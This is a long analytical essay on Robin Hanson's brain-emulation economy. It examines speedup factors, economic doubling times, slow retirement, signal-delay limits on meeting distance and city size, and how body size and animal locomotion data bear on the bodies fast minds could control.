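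Hanson's reply to Woolsey makes the 3D printer look like weak evidence. The economy he describes has to double its stock of advanced computers, and a printer that makes plastic and metal parts is little guide to how fast anyone can do that. A chip factory today takes years to build. Caplan's bottlenecks are therefore real, but he doesn't show that they would keep growth near its present rate once factories could make workers. By Hanson's account, Caplan seems to accept that standard growth models predict much faster growth in that case. He mainly objects that nobody designed those models for anything like it. A doubling time well under fifteen years seems plausible if emulations become cheap, but the arguments don't show that it would be a month.

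Hanson's preferred speed is inversely proportional to the economy's doubling time. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later post in which he expects the economy to double "every few months or faster", which allows a lower speed than his original estimate.

| Doubling time | k for a 100-year career | k for a 300-year career |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5,200 | 15,700 |
| 1 month (Hanson's choice) | 1,200 | 3,600 |
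| 3 months | 400 | 1,200 |
| 1 year | 100 | 300 |
| 7.5 years (twice the present growth rate) | 13 | 40 |
| 15 years (the present rate) | 6.7 | 20 |

If Caplan is right about growth, an emulation running at 13 times human speed could complete a century of work in one doubling of the economy. A kilo-em could still complete the same century of work in 36.5 days, while the economy grew by about 1 percent, but it would no longer need to run that fast to keep its skills current.

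Caplan also objects that the analysis depends on whose brains people choose to copy, and that at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong if people copied the most docile workers and enslaved the copies. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson lists results that he thinks would hold anyway, including the link between speed and the length of a useful career. He is right about the formula, since it doesn't include personality. But some personalities might stay flexible for longer and so have a larger L.

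### Slow retirement

An emulation that can no longer compete for work can keep running at a speed low enough for its savings to support. In Alexander's example, an emulation costs $100 a year to run at human speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of human speed it costs ten cents a year, which is what $10 earns at 1 percent interest, so the retiree can keep running indefinitely. It experiences one subjective week about every nineteen years.

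At these prices, $10 buys 36.5 subjective days at any speed, so slowing down helps the retiree by giving its savings time to earn interest. At 1 percent, the savings take a hundred clock years to earn another $10. If society collapses sooner than that, the retiree would get more subjective life by spending all its money at once. Savings that grew as fast as an economy doubling every month would earn another $10 in about six weeks. That interest would pay for about 80 percent of human speed, so the retiree would hardly need to slow down.

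Alexander's example leaves out the cost of storage, which would be about 14 cents a year at the prices in the last section. That alone is more than the ten cents of interest, and the retiree would need about $24 in savings. Alexander also describes copies that pool their savings and then all cease to exist except one, chosen at random. A thousand copies with $10 each would leave the survivor $10,000, enough to run at human speed on the interest.

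The larger problem is how long the surrounding society lasts. During one subjective minute for a milli-em, nearly 17 clock hours pass and a kilo-em lives almost two years. A war among fast emulations could begin and end while the retiree was reading the news. Hanson expects the whole age of emulations to last only a year or two of clock time. Two clock years would be two thousand subjective years for a kilo-em, or twenty careers, but only about seventeen and a half subjective hours for a milli-em. The retiree might survive into whatever came next, but Hanson says he can tell us little about that period.

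Caplan makes a similar calculation for biological humans, who would also be slow compared with most emulations. If each generation of emulations has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, he puts the risk at about 40 percent per clock year. That figure requires about a hundred generations per clock year. At k = 1,000, with thirty subjective years to a generation, there would be 33, which lowers the risk to about 15 percent. The seizure would then come after six clock years on average. If retired emulations faced the same risk, one living at human speed could expect six years of retirement, while a milli-em would experience a little over two days.

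## How far away a fast mind can react

Hanson expects signal delays to keep most working emulations from running much faster than a thousand times human speed. A faster mind experiences the same delay as a longer wait. Light takes a millisecond to travel 150 kilometres and back, which people talking at human speed don't notice, but two emulations running a thousand times faster would wait at least an extra subjective second for every reply.

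### The formula and Hanson's distances

Reaction distance is the greatest distance at which a signal can go out and return within one reaction time. A signal with speed v takes 2d/v of clock time to travel a distance d and come back. A human reaction time of t becomes t/k in an emulation. If the round trip just fits into the reaction time, then

**d = v × t / (2k)**

A mind at human speed, with a reaction time of a tenth of a second, has a reaction distance of 15,000 kilometres, since a signal at the speed of light (300,000 kilometres a second) can travel that far and back in that time. This is three-quarters of the way to the opposite side of the Earth. Dividing the distance by the speedup, k, gives Hanson's series: about 940 kilometres at k = 16, 60 at 256, 15 at 1,000 and 4 at 4,096. At k = 16 million, the reaction distance is about a metre.

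These distances are between the minds' hardware. Two emulations at the same virtual table may run on hardware 15 kilometres apart, and two on different virtual continents may share a rack. Hanson notes that an emulation whose virtual body goes too far from its brain will react late to whatever happens around it.

He says in his chapter summary that emulations can meet well when signal delays are shorter than reaction times, so kilo-ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other. The summary doesn't give the reaction time or the signal speed. A reaction time of a tenth of a subjective second would give 15 kilometres if the signal makes a round trip at the speed of light. So would a fifth of a subjective second if the round trip is at half the speed of light, which is the speed *Scales* gives for circuit boards.

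A note in Hanson's slides puts the delay across the circle of the next slower level at 3.2 seconds. This is compatible with a round trip of 0.1 seconds, at the speed of light, from the centre of an emulation's own circle to its edge. Hanson's levels are a factor of 16 apart, so the round trip from centre to edge would take 1.6 seconds in the next circle, and the round trip from one edge to the other would take 3.2 seconds. If the 3.2 seconds were instead measured from centre to edge, the delay in the emulation's own circle would be 3.2/16, or 0.2 seconds. A tenth of a second at the speed of light is the simplest assumption that fits all of Hanson's figures.

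A tenth of a second is short for a human reaction. Most people take about twice as long to press a button when a light comes on, and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds at full light speed would double every distance in the series. But a delay of one reaction time can be noticeable. If a friend normally flinches a tenth of a second after a loud noise, a delay of a tenth of a second will make her seem to take two tenths.

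### What real networks do to the figure

Messages rarely travel in a straight line at the speed of light. In optical fibre, light moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Cables follow streets and tunnels, and every switch on the way holds a message briefly before passing it on. Let g be the length of the cable divided by the straight-line distance, n the number of links in the route, and s the fixed delay that each link adds. The round trip then takes 2gd/v + 2ns, and the reaction distance becomes

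**d = (v / 2g) × (t/k − 2ns)**

where v is now the speed of light in fibre, about 200,000 kilometres a second.

Suppose a kilo-em wants to meet somebody in a city with a billion machines. If each switch has 64 branches, five levels of switches can reach them all, and a message going up through the levels and back down crosses about ten links. Senk and colleagues put the delay of a modern high-speed link at half a microsecond. Ten links there and ten back take 10 microseconds, which leaves 90 of the kilo-em's 100-microsecond reaction time. Light in fibre covers 18 kilometres in that time, or 9 each way. If the cable follows a grid of streets, a diagonal trip needs about 1.4 times as much cable as a straight line, so the reaction distance is 6.4 kilometres, less than half of Hanson's figure.

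The fixed delay matters more as k rises because the reaction time shrinks. At k = 10,000, ten modern links use up the whole reaction time, so a mind any faster could not react in time to anyone on the far side of them, even in the next building. With the older links that Senk and colleagues mention, which take 5 microseconds each, the limit would be k = 1,000.

| Speedup factor k | Light in a straight line | Fibre with ten modern links |
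|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 7,100 km |
| 16 | 940 km | 450 km |
| 256 | 59 km | 27 km |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 6.4 km |
| 4,096 | 3.7 km | 1.0 km |
| 65,536 | 230 m | none |
| 1,000,000 | 15 m | none |
| 16.8 million | 0.9 m | none |

Engineers could reduce the delay for a small group. A direct cable avoids the switches, and a radio or laser beam through the air travels in a straight line at nearly full light speed. But nobody could run a separate cable between every pair in a population of billions. Minds far above k = 10,000 would have to choose a building based on whom they wanted to interact with.

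Automated trading already faces a similar limit. A commenter in *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that trading machines decide so quickly that they can't usefully communicate with similar machines more than a few kilometres away. By the time a message arrives, conditions at the other end have changed. Light takes 20 microseconds to travel 3 kilometres and back, which would be the reaction time of an emulation at k = 5,000.

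### How much delay an activity can stand

People tolerate much longer delays in some activities than in others, so a kilo-em has several reaction distances. Setting t to the delay that humans tolerate in an activity gives the distance for that activity. At k = 1,000, with signals travelling at the speed of light, each tenth of a second of tolerated delay adds 15 kilometres.

People can converse despite fairly long delays. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards for telephone networks, recommends a delay of no more than 150 milliseconds in each direction, and advises network planners not to exceed 400. These limits correspond to round trips of 0.3 and 0.8 seconds. Kilo-ems could therefore talk comfortably at distances up to 45 kilometres, and with some awkwardness up to 120. On the fibre network above, the comfortable limit is about 21 kilometres.

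The engineer Keith Henson allows a longer delay in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, an article about uploaded minds, where he takes two subjective seconds as the longest round trip for something like a telephone call. He assumed this limit rather than measuring it, though astronauts on the Moon did talk to Earth with a round trip of about 2.6 seconds. For kilo-ems, two subjective seconds would limit such calls to a radius of 300 kilometres.

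Remote control needs quicker feedback, because the operator has to see the result of one movement before correcting the next. In 2001, surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, and saw their own movements on the screen about 155 milliseconds late. A kilo-em that tolerated the same subjective delay could operate on a patient 23 kilometres away. The operation shows that skilled people can work with such a delay, but not whether they could have managed a longer one.

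The strictest limits come from virtual reality. When someone wearing a headset turns her head, the computer has to redraw the scene, and if the new picture is late, the room seems to slide. In *Latency perception*, LaValle (2020) describes testing himself at the headset maker Oculus VR. In 2012 he could detect delays as short as about 40 milliseconds. After nearly two years of removing delays from the system, he could spot a 10-millisecond delay immediately.

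He got down to 2 by looking at an upright edge, such as a virtual door frame, from about two metres away, turning his head a few degrees from side to side twice a second, and checking whether the edge moved out of step. He warns that this isn't a scientific conclusion, and results from one very practised observer don't show what most people notice. But an emulation might have had far more than two years of practice.

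| Activity | Round trip in subjective time | Radius at k = 1,000 and light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, LaValle's careful test | 2 ms | 300 m |
| Virtual reality, noticed at once after practice | 10 ms | 1.5 km |
| Virtual reality, LaValle's limit in 2012 | 40 ms | 6 km |
| Meeting, Hanson's limit | 100 ms | 15 km |
| Transatlantic surgery | 155 ms | 23 km |
| Comfortable conversation | 300 ms | 45 km |
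| Conversation, planners' upper limit | 800 ms | 120 km |
| Conversation, Keith Henson's limit | 2 s | 300 km |

The virtual reality limits restrict meetings less than they seem to, because they apply to the link between a mind and the computer that draws its surroundings, and that computer can sit in the same rack as the brain. Only other people's words and movements need to come from far away. A kilo-em could turn its head and see the room stay still, while a friend 40 kilometres away would appear to nod a quarter of a second late.

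Software can also hide some of the delay by predicting movements. It can guess where a head will be in a few milliseconds and draw that view in advance. LaValle says many headsets achieve an effective delay of zero this way. Prediction works because a head can't change direction instantly, but it would help much less with what a friend is about to say. People also adjust to a constant delay after long exposure, though LaValle warns that the real world may seem to move for a while afterward.

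Hanson's 15 kilometres is therefore a reasonable middle value for meetings in which people respond to each other's gestures. A kilo-em who only wants to talk can be about three times as far away.

### The size of the machine that runs the mind

Signals within the emulation have to arrive on time too. In a biological brain, they take around 10 milliseconds to get from one side to the other. At speedup k, the machine has only 1/k of that time to deliver them. If T is the time a signal takes to cross the brain, the machine's greatest width is

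**w = v × T / k**

The factor of 2 is gone because the signal only has to travel one way. With T = 10 milliseconds and signals at two-thirds of light speed, the machine can be up to 2 kilometres wide at k = 1,000, 2 metres at k = 1,000,000 and 2 millimetres at k = 1 billion.

How wide a machine could be while running a million times faster than a human brain depends on which of the brain's signals it has to match. The fastest nerve fibres would carry a signal across a 15-centimetre brain in little more than a millisecond. If the machine's signals travelled at half the speed of light, it could be only about 19 centimetres wide to match that, not much larger than the brain itself. Zounds Productions' *The Speed of Thought* (2023) quotes a Mayo Clinic article that gives 20 to 45 milliseconds for a signal from the frontal to the parietal regions, which would allow a machine 4 to 9 metres wide.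 That figure is second-hand, and it may include the time neurons take to respond as well as the signal's travel time.

At k = 1,000, the limit is easy to meet, because the 20,000 graphics processors in Schons's estimate fill a large hall, but one shorter than 2 kilometres. At k = 1,000,000, the machine would have to fit into a cube about 2 metres on each side and shed megawatts of heat. Spreading the parts out would make them easier to cool but lengthen the wires.

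The hardware for neurons with short delays between them must be closer still. The shortest connections in the cortical test network deliver a spike in 0.1 milliseconds. At a million times human speed, the hardware for two neurons joined by such a connection could be no more than 2 centimetres apart.

The same formula rules out fast thinking in very large minds. Keith Henson distrusts proposals to build one mind out of an enormous collection of computers, such as a brain the size of the Moon, because its distant parts would have outdated information. Light takes nearly 12 milliseconds to cross the Moon's diameter of 3,500 kilometres, slightly longer than a signal takes to cross a human head. If all its parts had to stay in touch as closely as the parts of a brain do, a Moon-sized mind would think a little more slowly than a human.

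### Why a larger city favours slower minds

In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson cites estimates that when a city's population doubles, each inhabitant becomes about 10 percent more productive and patents per person rise by 21 percent, but the cost of traffic congestion per person rises by 34 percent. If these rates held for ten doublings, productivity would be 2.6 times as high and congestion nearly 19 times as costly. Hanson argues that congestion now limits the size of cities, and that emulations would largely escape it because most of them would meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware. Most emulations might then live in a few huge cities, or even in one.

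Signal delay would replace traffic as a limit. For two minds on opposite sides of a city of width W to meet, the width can't exceed their reaction distance, so

**k ≤ v × t / (2W)**

According to the *Introduction* to Hanson's book, typical emulations can meet anywhere in their city without noticeable delays. For kilo-ems (k = 1,000), this is true if the city is no more than 15 kilometres wide with signals travelling at the speed of light, or about 6 kilometres wide on the fibre network described above. If they only need to talk, the limits are 45 and 21 kilometres.

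Such a city could still have a very large population. Hanson observes that the typical community in each era has had roughly the square of the previous era's population, which suggests that the next era's typical community would have a trillion emulations. Suppose the city is 15 kilometres wide and a kilometre tall, and cooling and transport pipes take up half of its volume, as Hanson expects. A trillion minds would have nearly 90 litres of hardware space each, though cooling them would be much harder than finding room for them.

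Faster minds have a reason to live in the city centre, because an emulation there is never more than half the city's width from anybody else. It can run twice as fast as one at the edge and still meet everyone. Hanson expects that city centres will mostly house faster emulations, but that the very fastest will often be on the outskirts. He may be thinking of rent, since a mind at k = 1,000,000 has a reaction distance of 15 metres wherever it lives and would gain little from a central address.

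If a city doubles in width, its fastest fully connected minds must run half as fast. At constant height and density, doubling the population makes the city 1.4 times as wide, which lowers the speed limit by 29 percent. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that as cities and firms grow, they would tend to slow down for this reason, at least at their highest speeds, and that in return their members would have a wider range of people to deal with. Slowing down adds little to the cost of a subjective hour.

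It does affect careers. A career of L subjective years fits into one doubling of the economy only if k is at least L/D. Together with the limit on city width, this gives

**L / D ≤ k ≤ v × t / (2W)**

If the economy doubles every month and a career lasts a century, k must be at least 1,200, and the city can be at most 12.5 kilometres wide. If the economy doubles only once a year, a k of 100 is enough, and the city can be up to 150 kilometres wide. Hanson's choice of a thousand therefore assumes a compact city as well as rapid growth.

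The upper limit is less strict than the formula suggests. A fast mind in a dense city would have plenty of company within a few kilometres, and it could slow down for an occasional meeting with somebody farther away. At k = 10, two emulations can meet across 1,500 kilometres. But a meeting that feels an hour long to them would take six minutes of clock time, during which their colleagues at k = 1,000 would live through four days, so slowing down suits a rare negotiation better than daily teamwork.

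Moving the mind itself could take even longer. If an emulation takes up 2 petabytes, in the middle of Schons's range, sending it over a link that carries a trillion bits a second takes about four and a half hours, during which its colleagues would live through six months. A thousand such links in parallel would cut the transfer to 16 seconds, or four and a half subjective hours, which is closer to a commute between two cities today. An emulation that can meet people without moving avoids the transfer time.

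Keith Henson argues that delay would split civilisation into small communities. At k = 1,000,000, his two-second limit means that members of a community can be at most 300 metres apart. If each mind occupies a 10-centimetre cube and they form a single layer over a sphere 300 metres wide, the community has about 28 million members. He would sink it in the deep ocean for cooling. He allows each mind 20 kilowatts, but a mind running a million times faster than a brain would need 20 megawatts at the brain's efficiency. Unless the hardware were a thousand times more efficient than the brain, the community would use about thirty times as much energy as all of humanity does now.

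In *Henson On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that emulations could afford to run so fast, and he rejects the link between delay and the size of a culture. People had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and still have many separate cultures now that almost everyone can talk without delay. He thinks emulations might have some unit of organisation that spans the distance over which they can talk easily, but would also have important dealings beyond it.

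The delays support him. A fibre-optic message to the opposite side of the Earth and back takes about a fifth of a second, which feels like a little over three minutes to a kilo-em and 2.3 days to a mind at a million times human speed. (Keith Henson gives three days for the faster mind, but at the full speed of light, which he uses elsewhere, the trip would take a day and a half.) Both delays rule out conversation, but they are shorter than the weeks that letters once took within a single culture.

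## Bodies sized to match a fast mind

Hanson expects most emulations to work in virtual reality, but some jobs, such as repairing a cooling pipe, need a physical body. He argues that the body a mind finds natural to control shrinks in proportion to the mind's speed, so a kilo-em's body would be a millimetre tall.

### The argument and the heights

A limb's natural period is the time it takes to spring or swing back and forth once if nothing interferes. For the small moving parts of a human body this is a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are similar. Hanson thinks the limbs' periods explain the reaction times. A brain much slower than its limbs would correct every movement too late, while a much faster one would occasionally do better but use more resources than the improvement justified. So a controller's reaction time should be about as long as the shortest natural period of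 the thing it controls.

He also assumes that natural periods shrink in proportion to length. If an arm a tenth as long springs back in a tenth of the time, a mind running ten times faster will find it as easy to control as a human finds a human arm. The height of a matched body is then

**h = 1.7 metres / k**

This gives 11 centimetres at k = 16, 7 millimetres at 256, 1.7 millimetres at 1,000 and 0.4 millimetres at 4,096. A kilo-em's body would be the size of a small ant. With human proportions and density, it would weigh a billionth as much as a person, or about 0.07 milligrams. At k = 16.8 million the body would be about 100 nanometres tall, the size of a virus, and would contain only one or two million atoms, too few for working limbs.

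### Springing limbs and swinging limbs

Whether periods shrink in proportion to length depends on what moves the limb. In teaching notes on how animals scale, Ho suggests picturing an animal as a box. If all its sides are proportional to a length L, its areas are proportional to L² and its volume to L³.

Take a limb that works like a springy rod. Its mass m is proportional to L³. Its stiffness s rises with the fourth power of its thickness and falls with the cube of its length, so for rods of the same shape s is proportional to L. The period is

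T = 2π √(m/s) ∝ √(L³/L) = L

which is Hanson's assumption. A limb driven by muscle gives the same result. The muscle's force depends on its cross-section, which goes as L², and it pulls on a lever of length L, so the turning force goes as L³. The limb's resistance to turning goes as L⁵. Angular acceleration therefore goes as 1/L², and the time to turn through a given angle is proportional to L.

Gravity gives a different answer. A uniform rod hanging from one end swings with a period of

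T = 2π √(2L/3g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A leg 0.9 metres long takes about 1.6 seconds to swing forward and back. A leg 1,000 times shorter takes 0.049 seconds, which is only 32 times faster, and to a kilo-em that swing would last 49 subjective seconds. For the swing to keep up with the mind, the leg would have to shrink by a factor of k² instead of k. A kilo-em's body would then be 1.7 micrometres tall, about the length of a bacterium.

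This matters for walking, because people let their legs swing forward partly under gravity. Gravity also has to hold a walker down as the body arcs over the planted foot, which limits walking speed to roughly √(gL) for a leg of length L. That is 3 metres a second for a human leg and 9 centimetres a second for one a thousandth as long. At its limit the kilo-em would need 18 subjective seconds to cover its own height, while a strolling person needs just over one. If it tried to walk any faster, it would leave the ground at every step. Hanson's rule therefore holds for limbs driven by springs or muscles, and a designer could build a body that relied on those, but it wouldn't walk the way a human does.

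### Weak gravity and strong winds

Speeds in metres per second would seem normal to a kilo-em in a matched body, since it covers a thousandth of the distance in a thousandth of the time. Accelerations would not. Gravity makes a falling object 9.8 metres a second faster with every clock second, and so only about one centimetre a second faster with every subjective second. In the kilo-em's own units,

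**felt gravity = g / k**

which at k = 1,000 is a little under twice the gravity on Phobos, the larger moon of Mars. A fall from height h takes √(2h/g). For a human falling from her own height this is 0.6 seconds. For the kilo-em it is 0.019 seconds of clock time, or 19 subjective seconds, and the body lands at 18 centimetres a second. It would have plenty of time to decide how to land and no reason to care.

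Wind is a bigger danger. The force of a given wind scales with the area it strikes, or L², while weight scales with L³, so the force relative to weight is k times larger. A hurricane wind of about 40 metres a second pushes on a standing adult with a force equal to her weight. For a body a thousandth as tall, the wind speed needed is √1,000 times lower, or 1.3 metres a second, slower than walking pace. The true speed is probably lower still, because the viscosity of air adds to the drag at this size.

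The same calculation gives the body's maximum falling speed in air, again about 1.3 metres a second. A person reaches that speed by stepping off a ledge 8 centimetres high. *Animal Speed Scaling* (Klotz, 2015) quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane on the same effect in animals: a mouse can fall down a very deep mine shaft and walk away, but the same fall kills a rat.

The body would also stick to surfaces. The surface tension of water pulls with about 70 millionths of a newton on each millimetre of wet edge, roughly a hundred times the kilo-em's weight, so the kilo-em could not shake off a drop of water. Dry surfaces would be a problem too. The micro-bristle-bots in the World Economic Forum's *How a 3D micro-robot the size of an ant is the future* (2019) are about 2 millimetres long and weigh 5 milligrams. Their makers can print smaller ones, but as the mass falls, the adhesion between robot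 and surface can become very large. A kilo-em's body would weigh a seventieth as much as these robots. Some adhesion might help by holding the feet down where gravity can't.

Scaled-down eyes would hardly work. A 3-millimetre pupil would shrink to 3 micrometres, and light passing through such a small opening would spread enough to blur every point across about 13 degrees, more than the width of a fist at arm's length. The eye would also collect only a billionth as much light per subjective second as a human eye, because its pupil would have a millionth of the area and each subjective second would be a thousandth as long. The body would need disproportionately large eyes, or its controller would have to watch through cameras mounted elsewhere.

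### What animals can do

Animals range in size from smaller than a kilo-em's body to far larger than a human, so comparing them can show whether shorter bodies move and react proportionally faster.

Under Hanson's rule, a small body has to move very fast for its size. Usain Bolt covers about six times his own height in a second, according to Klotz. A matched kilo-em that sprinted as well as Bolt would cover 6,000 times its height in a second, and even one walking at an ordinary pace would cover more than 800. Smil's *On the Speed of Animals, Airborne and Earthbound* gives 16 body lengths a second for a cheetah and 322 for a Californian mite, *Paratarsotomus macropalpis*. If a kilo-em's body ran as fast as the mite for its size, it would seem to its owner to be shuffling slowly at 0.55 metres a second.

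Few animals come near the mite. Rospars and Meyer-Vernet (2021), in *How fast do mobile organisms respond to stimuli?*, compared the top speeds of 427 running and swimming species, from bacteria to the blue whale. The species typically took 78 milliseconds to move one body length, or about 13 lengths a second, and 95 percent took between 21 and 706 milliseconds. *The Bank Of Swimming Organisms at the Micron Scale (BOSO-Micro)* (2021) has similar figures for the smallest swimmers. The bacteria and other simple cells it lists are at most 10 micrometres long and typically swim at tens of micrometres a second.

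Rospars and Meyer-Vernet also gathered 175 response times from 81 species. Each is the time from a stimulus to the start of movement or muscle activity. Most are for startle responses, which are simpler and faster than deliberate reactions. The times range from 2.5 milliseconds for the escape of a copepod, a small crustacean, to 485 milliseconds for a white whale responding to a sound.

They fitted both sets of times against body mass. In animals of the same shape, mass is proportional to the cube of length, so tripling the fitted exponents gives the approximate exponents for length. Under Hanson's rule, the exponent for length would be 1.

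| Animals with more than one cell | Species | Typical time | Exponent for body length (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, all sizes | 74 | 22 ms | 0.11 (−0.03 to 0.24) |
| Response time, under 50 kg | 68 | 19 ms | −0.07 (−0.24 to 0.09) |
| Time to move one body length, all sizes | 357 | 69 ms | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.18) |
| Time to move one body length, under 50 kg | 300 | 59 ms | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) |

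None of these ranges comes close to 1. According to the fits for all sizes, an animal 1,000 times shorter than another responds about twice as fast and covers its own length about two and a half times as fast. Single cells respond more slowly than animals, averaging about 129 milliseconds, though that average comes from only seven species. In a bacterium, signalling molecules have to drift from the sensor to the motor.

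Among mammals alone, larger animals clearly tend to respond more slowly, because their nerve signals have farther to travel. A formula that Rospars and Meyer-Vernet take from earlier work puts this delay at 5.3 milliseconds multiplied by the 0.3 power of body mass in kilograms, which makes it nearly proportional to body length. The delay is 19 milliseconds for a 70-kilogram person and 1.6 milliseconds for a 20-gram mouse. But it is only part of the total response time, and a minor part in small animals.

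These results support Hanson's premise that controllers match their bodies but contradict his other premise, that a shorter body has proportionally shorter periods. Animals typically respond in about a third of the time they need to move one body length, as one would expect with matched controllers. Rospars and Meyer-Vernet suggest that evolution favours such a match because nerves that outpaced the body would waste energy. The response times reveal little about emulations, since they probably reflect how fast neurons can work. The movement times matter more, because an emulation's body would face the same mechanics.

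Body lengths per second are an imperfect measure of how fast limbs move, since a runner can take short strides or long ones, but the rule still fails when stride length is taken into account. If the mite covered only one body length per stride, its legs would cycle 322 times a second. A sprinter takes about two full strides a second, so a kilo-em whose body matched its mind would need 2,000.

### Why small animals fall behind

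The muscle argument above implies that a limb a thousandth as long should turn in a thousandth of the time, but real animals don't achieve this. Rospars and Meyer-Vernet explain why by adding a second limit, on power.

Let f be the greatest force a muscle exerts per unit of cross-section, about 200,000 newtons per square metre. Let ρ be the density of the body, 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and b the greatest power of active tissue, about 2,000 watts per kilogram. All three are roughly the same in animals of every size. If force is the limit, the time to move one body length is

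t = L √(ρ/f)

This is proportional to length, just as Hanson needs. But a muscle that pulls through its own length does f/ρ = 200 joules of work per kilogram, however long it is, and at 2,000 watts per kilogram that takes

t = f / (ρb) = 0.1 seconds

which doesn't depend on length at all. The longer of the two times sets the animal's top speed.

The two limits are equal at a length of 1.4 metres, close to human size. Force limits longer animals, and the time they take to move a body length grows with size. *Scaling the tail beat frequency and swimming speed in underwater undulatory swimming* (2023) finds this pattern among swimmers, whose top speed stops rising above a length of between half a metre and a metre and stays at around 5 to 10 metres a second. Power limits animals shorter than 1.4 metres. A body 1.7 millimetres long has enough force to cover its own length in 0.12 milliseconds,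 but its muscle needs about 100 milliseconds to supply the energy. Hanson's rule therefore works for bodies larger than a human's but not for the smaller ones his fast emulations would need.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the mite exceeds the power limit by a factor of about thirty. A runner with light legs doesn't have to accelerate its whole mass at each step, so the limit is a guide to what is typical and can be exceeded.

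### Whether machines could do better

The power limit comes from muscle, and engineers could use something else, but a matched body would need k times as much power per kilogram as a human body. Each kilogram moves at human speeds, so it has as much kinetic energy as a kilogram of a human, but it has to gain that energy in 1/k of the time. By the formula above, moving at 6,000 body lengths a second requires 1.2 million watts per kilogram, 600 times the maximum for active muscle.

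Walking is much less demanding. A person walking uses about 4 watts per kilogram, so a kilo-em's body would need something like 4,000. Good electric motors of ordinary size can deliver several thousand watts per kilogram, but building one that fits inside a leg less than a millimetre long is much harder. The moving masses in a phone's rotation sensor already vibrate many thousands of times a second, but they travel only a few micrometres, while a leg has to swing through a wide angle and push against something.

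If a battery can keep a human-sized robot walking for two hours, one with the same energy per kilogram would hold enough energy to keep the kilo-em's body walking for two subjective hours, or 7.2 seconds of clock time. Ordinary batteries can't release their charge that fast. The body also produces k times as much heat per kilogram as a human's, but because it is small, it has k times as much skin per kilogram. Each square centimetre of skin therefore has to shed only as much heat as a human's does.

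Engineers could leave out the battery by sending power from outside. Researchers already move small robots with magnetic fields, but according to the World Economic Forum article, they can't easily use the fields to control individual robots in a swarm. Magnetic fields would therefore suit a crowd of identical tools better than a thousand workers with different jobs.

Strong parts may also not be enough. Individual engineered motors, sensors and structures already match or exceed most of their biological counterparts, yet animals still outrun robots, apparently because animals' parts work together better. A matched body that strolls at k = 1,000 might be possible one day, but one that sprints would need actuators far more powerful than any known to work at that size. If engineers could only equal the mite's 322 body lengths a second, the natural speed for a mind in a 1.7-millimetre body would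 be about k = 54, since Bolt runs six body lengths a second.

### Where the mind would be

No emulation could carry its own brain in a body this small. A human brain scaled down with the rest of the body would occupy about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Fitting 100 trillion synapses into that space would leave each one a cube about 2.4 nanometres on a side, roughly ten atoms across. Energy would be an even bigger problem. A biological brain runs on about 20 watts, so an equally efficient emulation would need 20 kilowatts at k = 1,000. If the body were water, that much power would boil it all away in about ten millionths of a second.

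The mind would therefore run in a data centre within its reaction distance of the body, and control the body by radio or light. The body would still need sensors, and present ones are too heavy. *Bugbots could achieve big things*, a US National Science Foundation article about gnat-sized robots, says that even the lightest gyroscopes weigh 15 milligrams. That is as much as some of the robots it describes and over 200 times the weight of a kilo-em's whole body.

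An emulation that controls its body remotely is less tied to that body than Hanson's argument suggests. One emulation could use the body in the morning and another in the afternoon, and an emulation could keep bodies of several sizes and run at a different speed for each.

A simple automatic controller could also handle the fastest movements. Human pilots take about a fifth of a second to react, but they can fly small drones because onboard electronics correct the balance hundreds of times a second. An emulation at human speed could likewise direct a 1.7-millimetre body if reflexes built into the machine kept it upright. Without them, the body would hit the ground in 0.019 seconds, before the emulation noticed the fall. The controller does have to match the body's shortest period, as Hanson says, but it can be separate from the mind.

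### A fast mind in a human-sized body

A kilo-em that borrowed a human-sized robot would have to wait for its limbs between decisions. Reaching for a cup takes about half a second, which would be more than eight subjective minutes. If the robot tripped, the kilo-em would have nearly ten minutes to plan its landing, but the arms might still not get into place in time, because a faster mind would not make them stronger or lighter.

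Waiting for a human-sized body to move is expensive, since an hour of work in one costs 1,000 times as much at k = 1,000 as at human speed. That expense might be justified for a few seconds, such as to catch something fragile, but rarely for an hour.

The obvious remedy is to slow down. Hanson says emulations could change speed by moving to different hardware, so a kilo-em could drop to human speed, do an hour's repairs and return. It would pay for only one subjective hour, but its colleagues would live through nearly 42 days in that time.

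A copy could do the repairs instead. It would run at human speed in the robot while the original carried on with its own work at k = 1,000. The copy would start with all of the original's knowledge of the job, but it would have to describe what it found, because the original wouldn't share its memories of the repair.

For work that doesn't require moving matter, a virtual body is better than either. The programmer can choose the mass and strength of its limbs, and can set gravity so that a dropped cup takes half a subjective second to reach the floor. A kilo-em in a virtual office can have a body 1.7 metres tall that moves like a human's, without the problems of wind, water or power.

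A fast mind could also keep itself busy by controlling several slow bodies. At k = 16, it could look after 16 human-sized robots by giving each robot one subjective second per clock second. Hanson expects fast emulations to coordinate more tasks and slow ones to do fewer tasks better. Each time the controller switched robots, it would have to remember what the next one was doing. The arrangement would suit steady work like carrying loads better than work where any robot might need help at any moment.

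### Slow minds for large machines

The same rule implies that large machines suit slow minds. A machine 17 metres tall, such as a big excavator, would match an emulation running at a tenth of human speed. That emulation would react in a second or two and cost about a tenth as much per clock hour. A milli-em, which runs at a thousandth of human speed, would match a body 1.7 kilometres tall, about twice the height of the tallest building. Hanson expects working emulations to run faster than milli-ems, and one reason would be the lack of bodies that size.

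Animals support the rule better in this direction. The fastest animals are of intermediate size, as Smil points out, so the largest take longer to move one body length. Rospars and Meyer-Vernet estimate that *Tyrannosaurus rex*, at about ten tonnes, needed around a second. Reaction times increase less with size, and an elephant's is only about four times the average for multicellular animals.

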